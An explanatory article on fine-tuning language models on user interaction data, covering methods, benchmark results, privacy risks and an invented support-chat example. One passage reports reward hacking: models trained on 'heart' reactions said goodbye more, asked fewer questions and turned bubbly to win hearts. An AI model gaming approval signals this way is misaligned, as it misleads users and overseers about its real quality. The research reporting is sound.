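# Fine-tuning language models on user interaction data: gains for applications and risks to privacy

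## What is fine-tuning on user interaction data?

Fine-tuning on user interaction data means training a language model further on records of people using it, including their messages, the model's answers, and the ratings, edits and accepted or dismissed suggestions that follow. Companies do this to adapt a general model to a specific product, such as a shop's support chat, a code editor or a tool that drafts doctors' notes. Many start from a general model made by another company. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Interaction records are useful for training because they show what customers ask and where the model fails, but they also include private information that customers typed.

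In an invented example, Dana Whitlock buys a lamp from an online shop, and it arrives with a cracked shade. She tells the shop's support assistant that order 48213 came broken and asks for the replacement to go to her sister's flat at 17 Alder Lane, Norwich, where she is recovering from a hip operation. The assistant answers that she must first post the lamp back, at her own cost, within 14 days. This is wrong, so Dana clicks the thumbs-down under the answer and points out that the shop's damage page promises a free replacement and lets her keep the old lamp. The assistant apologises and confirms that a new lamp will go to 17 Alder Lane. The shop logs the whole exchange, including Dana's thumbs-down and comment.

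### Tokens, weights and loss

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

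The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its input. The leading models have more than a trillion of them, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a technical article from an AI company. Training is the process that sets the weights, and it needs a measure of error, the loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss in the example is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Over a text of T predictions the training program takes the average:

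loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(next token | all tokens before it)

An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction.

Pre-training repeats this over tens of trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web. Nobody has to label anything, since the text already contains the right answer at every position. The resulting pre-trained model continues text very well but follows requests badly. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, reprint two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, both of which are reasonable as continuations of a text. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it finished the sentence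 in English.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning starts with the pre-trained weights and adjusts some or all of them using a much smaller and more specific dataset. According to Jurafsky and Martin, a typical run makes several passes over some thousands of examples, at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training. Anything that remains of Dana's chat in the model takes the form of slight changes to the weights, not a separate record of the text, but such changes can be enough for a model to reproduce a passage word for word.

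In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with an answer that the model should reproduce, and the loss is the same next-token loss as before. Usually only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, and the prompt serves as context (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). The shop could pair Dana's first message with a correct reply from a support worker and train until the model gives that reply a high probability. Even so, training on the assistant's last message would train the model to produce "17 Alder Lane", because that message repeats Dana's address.

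Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model produces an answer, the answer gets a score (the reward), and the update makes that answer more likely if the score was high and less likely if it was low. A thumbs-down can serve directly as a low score. Where ratings are scarce, a company can first train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank several answers to the same prompt. They then trained a reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the odds of people preferring one to the other. A difference of 1 means a 73% chance. Such a model can score answers that nobody has rated. Its scores are imperfect, and a model trained too hard to raise them ends up producing answers that score well but that people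 don't like, so Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of training. It freezes the original weights and, for each large weight matrix W, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which are the only parts trained. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 65,536 if the shorter side of each is 8. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take up 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 complete copies. This makes it practical to keep a separate version for each customer or product.

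In experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA usually gave up very little compared with full fine-tuning. It matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions, but fell behind when the data exceeded what the added weights could hold. In reinforcement learning, it kept up even at a width of 1. The article explains this with a rough count of information. A supervised example can teach the model something at every token, whereas a scored answer provides about one bit (good or bad). Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each therefore provide about 320,000 bits, and the smallest LoRA on a model with 8 billion weights has 3 million weights to hold them. By the same count, a thumbs-down gives a model far less information about Dana than the text of her chat does, although the answer she rated may itself contain her details.

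### What products record

GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, published a list in March 2026 of what it may collect for training from users of Copilot, its coding assistant. The list includes:

- what users send to Copilot, including the code snippets shown to the model
- suggestions that users accepted or modified
- the code around the cursor, and users' comments and documentation
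- file names, the structure of the project and how users move around in it
- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

A support chat yields less: the messages, the answers, a few ratings, and the moment at which the customer stopped writing.

Some of these records are judgements, and others are only raw material for training. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, like Dana's thumbs-down. Its meaning is fairly clear, but asking for it interrupts people. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from behaviour. A programmer who accepts a suggestion and keeps the code has probably approved of it, while one who rewrites half of it has probably approved of only the half they kept.

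In chat, most of the implicit feedback is in the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of chatbot conversations and sorted this feedback into five types from earlier work. A user may praise the answer, rephrase the request, say the answer is wrong, say it is wrong and how to fix it, or ask for something that was missing. Dana's second message is of the fourth type. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the user messages that came late in longer conversations, though very little of it was praise.

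Researchers define explicit and implicit feedback differently. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why chatbot users give so little feedback, counts corrections as explicit and reserves "implicit" for signals such as clicks, skips and time spent on an item. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025), a survey, puts corrections in a separate category. For chat logs, the usage of Liu and colleagues, who count corrections as implicit, fits better. Dana wrote her correction to get a lamp, and a person or program still has to infer from it that the earlier answer was unsatisfactory.

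Abandoned chats are hard to interpret. A customer who stops replying after the first response may have found the answer, or may have given up and phoned the shop. Without more information, such as a second chat about the same order an hour later, the silence is weak evidence of either.

Dana's chat contains most of these kinds of record at once, and its useful parts and its private parts are largely different parts:

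| Part of the chat | Use for training | Private? |
|---|---|---|
| Request to replace a broken item and send it elsewhere | A situation the assistant must handle | Not by itself |
| Order number 48213 | None; any number would do | Yes, it leads to her account |
| 17 Alder Lane, Norwich | None; any address would do | Yes, and it is her sister's home |
| The hip operation | None | Yes, it is health information, with no name or number in it |
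| The wrong answer about returns | An answer to make less likely | No |
| The thumbs-down | Marks that answer as bad, without a reason | Hardly |
| The correction | Supplies the right policy, after a check | No |
| The assistant's last message | A decent example of putting a mistake right | Yes, it repeats the address |

The check in the seventh row is needed because customers misremember policies, and a few invent them. A shop that trained on every correction without checking it would end up with an assistant that grants refunds to anyone who insists. The useful information in this example is easy to separate from the private information partly because of the kind of conversation chosen. In a chat about symptoms or debts, the private facts are the substance of the request, and the conversation makes little sense as training material without them.

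### Using the records without changing the weights

The simplest other way for the shop to benefit from Dana's complaint is to change the prompt. Most chat products place a fixed block of instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types. It can be long, and Jurafsky and Martin give the length of the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as 1,700 words. The shop can add a sentence stating that breakages are free to replace, and the assistant will have the right policy from the next chat on. The shop can also add a few past chats as examples. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting doesn't change the model's weights. It changes only the text the model receives, and therefore the calculation for that one answer.

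Retrieval automates the choice of what to add to the prompt. The shop keeps its help pages and old support chats in a searchable database, and when a customer writes about a cracked vase, the software finds the most relevant passages and adds them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Memory works the same way, with a separate database for each user. The software would add a note that Dana is staying in Norwich only to prompts in Dana's later chats.

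If the shop keeps Dana's words in a data store, it can find, correct or delete them, or restrict them to her own account. Fine-tuned weights are used for every customer, and they contain no separate record of Dana's that the shop could delete. A data store can leak too. If the shop puts raw chats into a shared store and forgets the access checks, the assistant may well give her address to the owner of the vase. But that is an ordinary software error, which an engineer can trace to a record and fix.

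Companies still fine-tune because prompts have limits. Every added passage makes each request longer, and Jurafsky and Martin report that additional examples in a prompt bring diminishing returns. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning services and so has an interest in the conclusion, writes that retrieval with an off-the-shelf model often fell short in accuracy and reliability when developers took on complex tasks. Many products combine the methods, keeping facts that change, such as stock levels and prices, in a data store and training tone and procedure into the weights.

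### From InstructGPT to live products

An early and influential case is InstructGPT, a family of models that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022. They used prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where a recurring notice told people that the company could use their data for training. They left out data from customers' finished products, kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered personal details out of the training prompts. Users supplied only the prompts, while about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. On test prompts from customers whose prompts were not used in training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged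 that a contractor reading a prompt may misjudge what its writer wanted.

Newer products take the judgement from users too. GitHub first trained on data from Microsoft employees, and in March 2026 announced that from April 24 it would add interaction data from people on Copilot's individual plans unless they opted out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, also from March 2026, describes how Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and releases a retrained model as often as every five hours.

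## How does a logged conversation become a training signal?

A chat log records what people typed and what the model answered, but rarely which answers were good. Product companies keep their logs private, so most published experiments on this problem use one of two public collections of real conversations. WildChat contains over a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to share the logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and rank the answers. Liu and colleagues point out that Arena visitors come to test models, so their chats are shorter and contain more trick questions, while WildChat is closer to everyday use.

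Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a third dataset, WildFeedback, from WildChat conversations. They had GPT-4 check each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a report of a factual error. About 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange contained at least one such sign. They used these conversations to build 20,281 preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer the user would prefer and one the user would not.

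### How much of a log is feedback?

Estimates of the feedback in WildChat vary widely. Shi and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 4.4% of messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classed 26.5% of user messages as new attempts that came with feedback, using a broader definition that includes any refinement or clarification of a request. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked only at follow-up messages and found 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral. A company that counts complaints in its own logs can therefore get a number several times larger or smaller by rewording the instructions to the model that counts them.

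Praise is rare in every count. Users who are happy with an answer mostly move on to the next request. In the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), 3.5% of programmers' replies to coding assistants were positive and 20% were negative. Complaints also become common in long conversations. After the fifth exchange, 83% of the user messages that Jin and colleagues classified were new attempts with feedback.

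Automatic labelling adds its own errors. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the conversations they had labelled by hand. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and about 40% of the messages it flagged contained none. Larger models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and found that most of the positive and negative ones were right.

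Even correctly labeled feedback can train a model toward the wrong behavior. Liu and colleagues found that prompts whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. Some of these users were jailbreaking, or trying to get the model to do something its maker had trained it to refuse, and they praised it when it complied. Users also complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request.

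Peng and colleagues measured how such complaints affect a reward model. They searched their training data for these complaints and corrected 572 labels out of about 186,000 examples. On sensitive prompts where refusing was the right answer, the reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. But on harmless prompts where the model should help, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%. A few hundred labels in a very large set were enough to move the reward model a long way toward or away from refusing.

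### Training on the logged answers

The most direct way to train on a log is supervised fine-tuning that treats every logged answer as correct. This only makes sense if the logged answers are better than what the model would write now.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the answers in WildFeedback. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 37.9 to 18.9. This score is the percentage of its answers that a judge model prefers to a reference model's, corrected for length. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit, it fell from 81.9 to 73.2. Scores also fell on maths and coding prompts (9.0 to 3.1) and on knowledge questions (58.1 to 51.2). The creative writing score rose from 8.0 to 12.6, although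 the article reports damage across all the benchmarks.

The main cause is the quality of the answers. Some came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a once-leading product that does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests. Users had also expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't take into account. With Dana's chat, it would train the assistant to tell the next customer to post the lamp back.

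Discarding the answers that users disliked can make a model worse. When the Qwen Team gave zero weight to the disliked parts of its coding logs, the average score on three programming benchmarks dropped from 41.8% to 37.2%, probably because even a failed attempt contains a lot of good work.

If a company trains its current model on all the answers in a log, and the log is a fair sample of what that model already writes, the model learns nothing on average. Over such a sample, the average of ∇log π(y | x), the direction that makes answer y to prompt x more likely, is exactly zero. For the model to learn anything, the company has to treat some answers differently from others, and it needs information from another source, such as its users, to decide which ones.

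### Rewriting the answer to meet the complaint

Dana's correction includes the right policy, so a writer model could use it to write the answer she should have received. The model reads her question, the assistant's answer and her complaint, then writes a better answer. The company trains its assistant to give that answer when it sees only her question.

Removing the complaint is the risky step because the next person who types the same question may not want what one user wanted after seeing the first answer. Anyone with a broken lamp would, like Dana, want to know about the free replacement. But if a user asks for a poem about autumn and then says it should have been about his dog, the next person who asks for an autumn poem won't want one about that dog.

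Liu and colleagues tested the method on both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, with GPT-4o-mini as the writer. GPT-4o-mini is better than most of the models in the logs, so almost anything it writes would help. To separate that effect from the effect of the complaints, they also had it answer the same questions from scratch, without seeing either the complaint or the old answer. They fine-tuned two models of about seven billion weights, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations for each variant. Then they scored them on MTBench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer and harder questions in WildBench, which come from the same source as WildChat. These are the results for training on WildChat logs:

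| Training data | Vicuna, MTBench | Mistral, MTBench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random chats, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Chats with a complaint, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Chats with a complaint, answered using it | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training helped on MTBench but hurt both models on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Training on the LMSYS logs produced the same pattern on WildBench, while on MTBench the complaints helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral. On WildBench, training on random chats worked as well as or better than training on chats chosen because something had gone wrong.

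Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes follows the stated ones less closely. In a further comparison that supports this, they had a reward model choose between the rewritten answer and the answer written from scratch for chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It chose the rewritten answer 19% of the time when given only the original question, and 48% of the time when also given the user's complaint. The rewritten answers did take the complaint into account, but they were worse answers to the original question.

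Jin and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different method and got a more favourable result. The model being trained, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrites its own answers. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes a pair of answers to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. The model also receives a short persona, a summary of the user's preferences that a language model wrote from that user's earlier chats.

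They tested the result on held-out WildChat conversations, using OpenAI's o3 to judge how the user would rate each answer against ChatGPT's original. The model trained on rewrites guided by complaints won 52.0% of these comparisons, and the model trained on answers written from scratch won 46.3%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which doesn't judge answers for a particular user, the two models scored almost the same, at 35.2 and 34.7. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding, since a complaint mostly carries information about the person who made it.

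Much of the gain in these experiments came from filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded every rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and then discarded pairs of low overall quality. On the user-based test, the model gained more than 20 points over the starting model with the filters, but only 2.5 without them. The researchers also replaced ChatGPT's answers with answers from Llama to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so the complaints in their pairs refer to answers that the model in training never gave.

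#### Filtering by what the model could have guessed

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system built around filtering. UNO first drops conversations with no follow-up message. For the rest, the model turns the user's reaction into a short list of rules. If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its effect on society, the rules are to write in a plain news style and to stress the practical impact. UNO then drops conversations that yield no rules. For those that remain, the model revises its answer to follow the rules, and the old and new answers form a preference pair.

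UNO next groups similar conversations into clusters and calculates what Wang and colleagues call the cognitive gap. The model predicts the rules from the user's question alone, and a second, smaller model scores how far these predictions are from the rules in the log, on a scale from 0 to 1. A small gap means the feedback is roughly what the model would have predicted. A large gap can mean that the user supplied information the model lacked or that the feedback was nonsense, and the model cannot distinguish the two cases. Dana's correction would probably score a large gap, because nothing in her question reveals what the shop promises on its damage page.

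The argument for trusting small gaps is an application of Bayes' rule. Let α be the share of good data. Let P_H and P_N be the chances that a good example and a noisy example, respectively, have a gap below some small threshold. Then the share of noise among the examples below the threshold is at most

1 / (1 + α × P_H / P_N)

If half the data is good and good examples are nine times as likely as noisy ones to show a small gap, the bound is about 18%. At large gaps, good and noisy examples look alike, so half of the examples would be noise. The ratio of nine is only an illustration, but the theory assumes the ratio is large and treats noise as random. Noise isn't random when users all push for the same wrong thing, such as refunds the shop doesn't owe.

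For clusters with a small gap, UNO trains a LoRA on the preference pairs and keeps it only if its answers beat the original model's on held-out conversations. For clusters with a large gap, and those that fail this test, UNO trains a LoRA as a critic instead. When a new question falls into such a cluster, the unchanged model drafts an answer, the critic predicts what a user would object to, and the model revises the draft. This keeps doubtful feedback from directly altering the model that writes the answers. On average, answering takes 1.5 to 1.8 times as long.

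Wang and colleagues tested UNO mostly on MemoryBench, where a program simulates the users. On tasks with a short question and a long answer, UNO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 74.4 to 77.1, while plain DPO on the same pairs lowered it to 70.4 and supervised fine-tuning to 70.0. On tasks with long inputs and short answers, UNO raised the score of phi-4, a Microsoft model, from 46.5 to 52.6, while plain DPO lowered it to 32.6. UNO also beat the other methods on real chats from WildChat, as judged by a reward model. The results with simulated users are weaker evidence than those from real chats, because simulated users stay on topic and always react to the answer they just received.

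### Reward models built from users' reactions

A rewritten answer helps only with questions like the one in the log. With a reward model, a company can collect reactions once and reuse them throughout training.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a training signal based on a single reaction, the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to an answer. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlate with users returning. When the share of a new user's first-day answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are only correlations, and people who like a product may press more hearts.

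Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples in which they raised the proportion to one in ten, and labelled each answer 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. The answers labelled 0 therefore include bad ones and many good ones that readers didn't bother to mark. The researchers trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to estimate the probability of a heart, which they call P[Love]. To check the estimates, they scored ten successive versions of Meta's chat model on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the share of answers that got hearts when Meta tried those versions on users.

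They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards: helpfulness as judged by paid annotators, safety, and P[Love]. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and the program picked the highest-scoring one to train on. A penalty limited how far the model drifted from the starting model. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love], and each answered at least a million prompts from real users.

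| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand answers to 1.28. For the moderate version, the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, so the true gain could be close to zero.

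The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score should measure. People tend to tap the heart as they leave a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average answer to get one. The trained models therefore asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user who had typed gibberish. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship advice and casual companionship, and the most visible change was a bubblier tone. An assistant trained this way would speak very warmly to Dana about the lamp without knowing any more about the replacement.

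P[Love] also penalised some justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter the relevant examples out of the training data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

Peng and colleagues trained their reward model, WildReward, on users' written reactions in WildChat. They sorted these into rejection (level 1), correction of an error (2), positive engagement (3) and explicit satisfaction (4), and discarded neutral reactions. For a given answer, the model estimates the probabilities that the user's reaction will be above levels 1, 2 and 3, and the score is one plus their sum. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. The weak point is "positive engagement", because it includes relevant follow-up questions, which don't always signal approval. For example, a customer might ask what the assistant meant by "at your own cost".

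Even so, WildReward compares well with reward models trained on paid annotators' rankings. Peng and colleagues tested it against eight of them. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where a wrong answer may be longer or better formatted than the right one, the larger version of WildReward chose correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of the eight. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0% and the best conventional model scored 95.1%. With the amount of data held equal, data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. Jin and colleagues saw the same effect with rewrites, where data from 1,268 users worked better than a similar amount from 10.

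Peng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 prompts, using WildReward to pick the best and worst of several answers to each. In one run the model wrote all the answers before training began, and in another it wrote new ones at every step. The second run therefore used on-policy data, meaning data from the same version of the model that is being trained. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 58.6 with the answers written in advance, and to 62.6 with new ones. Comparisons between old answers become less useful as the model changes, because it stops writing those answers. Every log has this problem to some degree. Using a reward model to score new answers in place of users avoids it, as does Cursor's practice of collecting programmers' reactions to each version it releases.

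Jin and colleagues also have a reward method that needs no user reactions to the answers. For each request, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct writes 64 answers. An existing reward model scores them with the user's persona as input, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair for DPO. The AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose from 20.9 to 77.9, but the same procedure without personas reached 77.0, so almost all of the improvement on that benchmark came from the existing reward model. The personas made a difference on the test of personalisation, where answers beat ChatGPT's 61.0% of the time with them and 52.7% without. Ten people who each compared 50 answers preferred the persona-trained model to the starting model 74.0% of the time. The method needs enough of a person's history to summarise, and the test included only users with at least ten conversations.

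### Learning from the user's next message, token by token

A reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but Dana objected to one part of what the assistant told her, and the polite opening was fine. Self-distillation from user interactions, a method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, scores each token separately and doesn't use a reward model. Distillation normally means training a model to imitate the probabilities of a stronger one. Here the stronger model is the same model after it has read the user's reply.

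The score for each token is

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

In this formula:

- x is the conversation up to and including the user's request
- y is the answer in the log, y_i is its i-th token, and y_<i stands for the tokens before that one
- o is the user's next message, the one that came after the answer
- π(a | b) is the probability that the model gives to a after reading b
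- A_i is the advantage, positive if the user's reply makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely

To get the first term, the program adds o to the prompt, with a note that o is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. It then calculates how probable the old answer would have been with this prompt. The model doesn't write a new answer.

The article illustrates this with a user who writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then complains: "I said YES or NO only." So x is the question, y is the six-token reply and o is the complaint. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, with natural logarithms:

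| Token y_i | Probability without the complaint | Probability with the complaint | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.13 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.75 | 0.60 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the comma. A model that has read the complaint would stop after "YES", so it gives the comma very little probability. The words "water is wet" are barely penalized because both calculations take the earlier tokens as given, and after "YES," those words are a natural way to finish the sentence whether or not the model has read the complaint.

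Training then moves the weights in the direction

Σ A_i × ∇log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where each term makes token y_i more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. With the comma less likely, more probability is left for ending the answer after "YES". Supervised fine-tuning uses the same sum with every A_i set to 1, so it would make the comma more likely. A thumbs-down used as a reward puts the same negative number on every token, and would discourage the correct "YES" as well.

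#### Results on real conversations

For training data, Kleine Buening and colleagues took the roughly 20,000 conversations in WildFeedback and dropped about 6,000 in which the user never replied to an answer. The remaining 14,000 gave about 50,000 interactions, each made up of a history, an answer and the user's next message. As a comparison, they drew 14,000 conversations at random from WildChat, without any selection for feedback. Qwen3-8B scored as follows:

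| Benchmark | Before training | After WildFeedback | After random WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains from WildFeedback are modest, but they appear on every test. Training on random chats gave about half the gain on the first two benchmarks and a small loss on maths and coding. On the same WildFeedback conversations, self-distillation raised the smaller Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 37.9 to 46.1, whereas supervised fine-tuning, which copies the answers, had halved it. However, the model's maths and coding score fell from 9.0 to 7.8 with self-distillation, and two models from the Olmo 3 family improved only slightly.

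The random chats did so little damage because, when the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, reading it barely changes the probabilities, and every A_i is close to zero. In one of the article's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks "What is 27*4?", and the training signal almost vanishes. The method therefore doesn't need a separate program to sort feedback from other messages.

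The method relies on the model understanding the complaint, which may be why smaller and less thoroughly trained models gained less or got worse on some tasks. The experiments also had Qwen score answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the calculation only approximates the on-policy version. A company that logged conversations with its own current model would not have this problem.

Like rewriting, self-distillation can treat a user's change of mind as a correction. When a user asks for a more formal version of a draft email, words in the draft such as "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative scores, and the model learns to write work emails more formally from the start. That is right if the user wanted formality all along, but wrong if the first draft was what they had asked for.

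The model also tends to treat what the user says as true, including an invented refund policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles for interpreting the user's message to the note that introduces it.

#### Adapting to one user

The article also reports that the method can fit a model to one person's taste, though the users in these tests were simulated. In the first test, Qwen3-8B played a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, and Qwen3-4B learned from its replies while summarising posts. The trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. The trained model did at least as well as the original did with a description of the user's taste in its prompt.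 When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

In another test, Qwen3-8B had 1,500 interactions with a simulated user who acquired a new preference every 500 interactions, such as a dislike of emojis or of empty praise. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user because smaller models had been too unreliable.

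These simulated users were much easier to learn from than real ones. They were instructed to comment briefly on every answer, and only on how well it matched their assigned taste. In the WildChat figures, real users give no clear reaction to most answers, and a shop's customer may write once about a lamp and not come back for a year. The model that played the simulated users also judged the results, and it was instructed to ignore whether the answers were correct.

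## How much do applications improve, and when do they get worse?

Companies that train on interaction data report gains of 2% to 40% on the measures they track. Almost all of these figures come from the companies themselves, and most concern coding tools, where a programmer who accepts or deletes a suggestion leaves a clear record. The most reliable come from A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a model to different groups of users at the same time and compares the results. Even in these tests, the new version often includes other changes, such as more training on code or a shorter prompt, so interaction data alone seldom accounts for the gain.

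### Suggestions in a code editor

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. The model runs at every keystroke and cursor movement, over 400 million times a day. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), explain how Cursor trains this with a reward. In their simplified version, the model gets 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it shows nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, the expected reward for showing it is

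0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.15 at a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 at a 10% chance. Showing it is better than showing nothing when the chance is above 25%. A company that wants a different threshold t can set the rewards for acceptance and rejection to 1 − t and −t, which makes the expected reward p − t, where p is the chance of acceptance. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest changes elsewhere in the code.

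An older solution is to filter suggestions with a separate model. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead changed the suggestion model itself, which already analyses the code in far more detail. To find the direction that raises the expected reward, Cursor averages the reward times ∇log π over many suggestions, where π is the probability the model gives to a suggestion. That average is correct only for on-policy data, meaning suggestions made by the version being trained, so Cursor releases new versions throughout the day. Releasing a version and collecting users' reactions takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

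The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, programmers who used to accept 30 of every 100 suggestions would now accept about 30 of 79, and reject 49 instead of 70. The benefit is fewer interruptions. Training rewarded accepted suggestions, so the result shows that it worked as intended, but not that programmers got more done.

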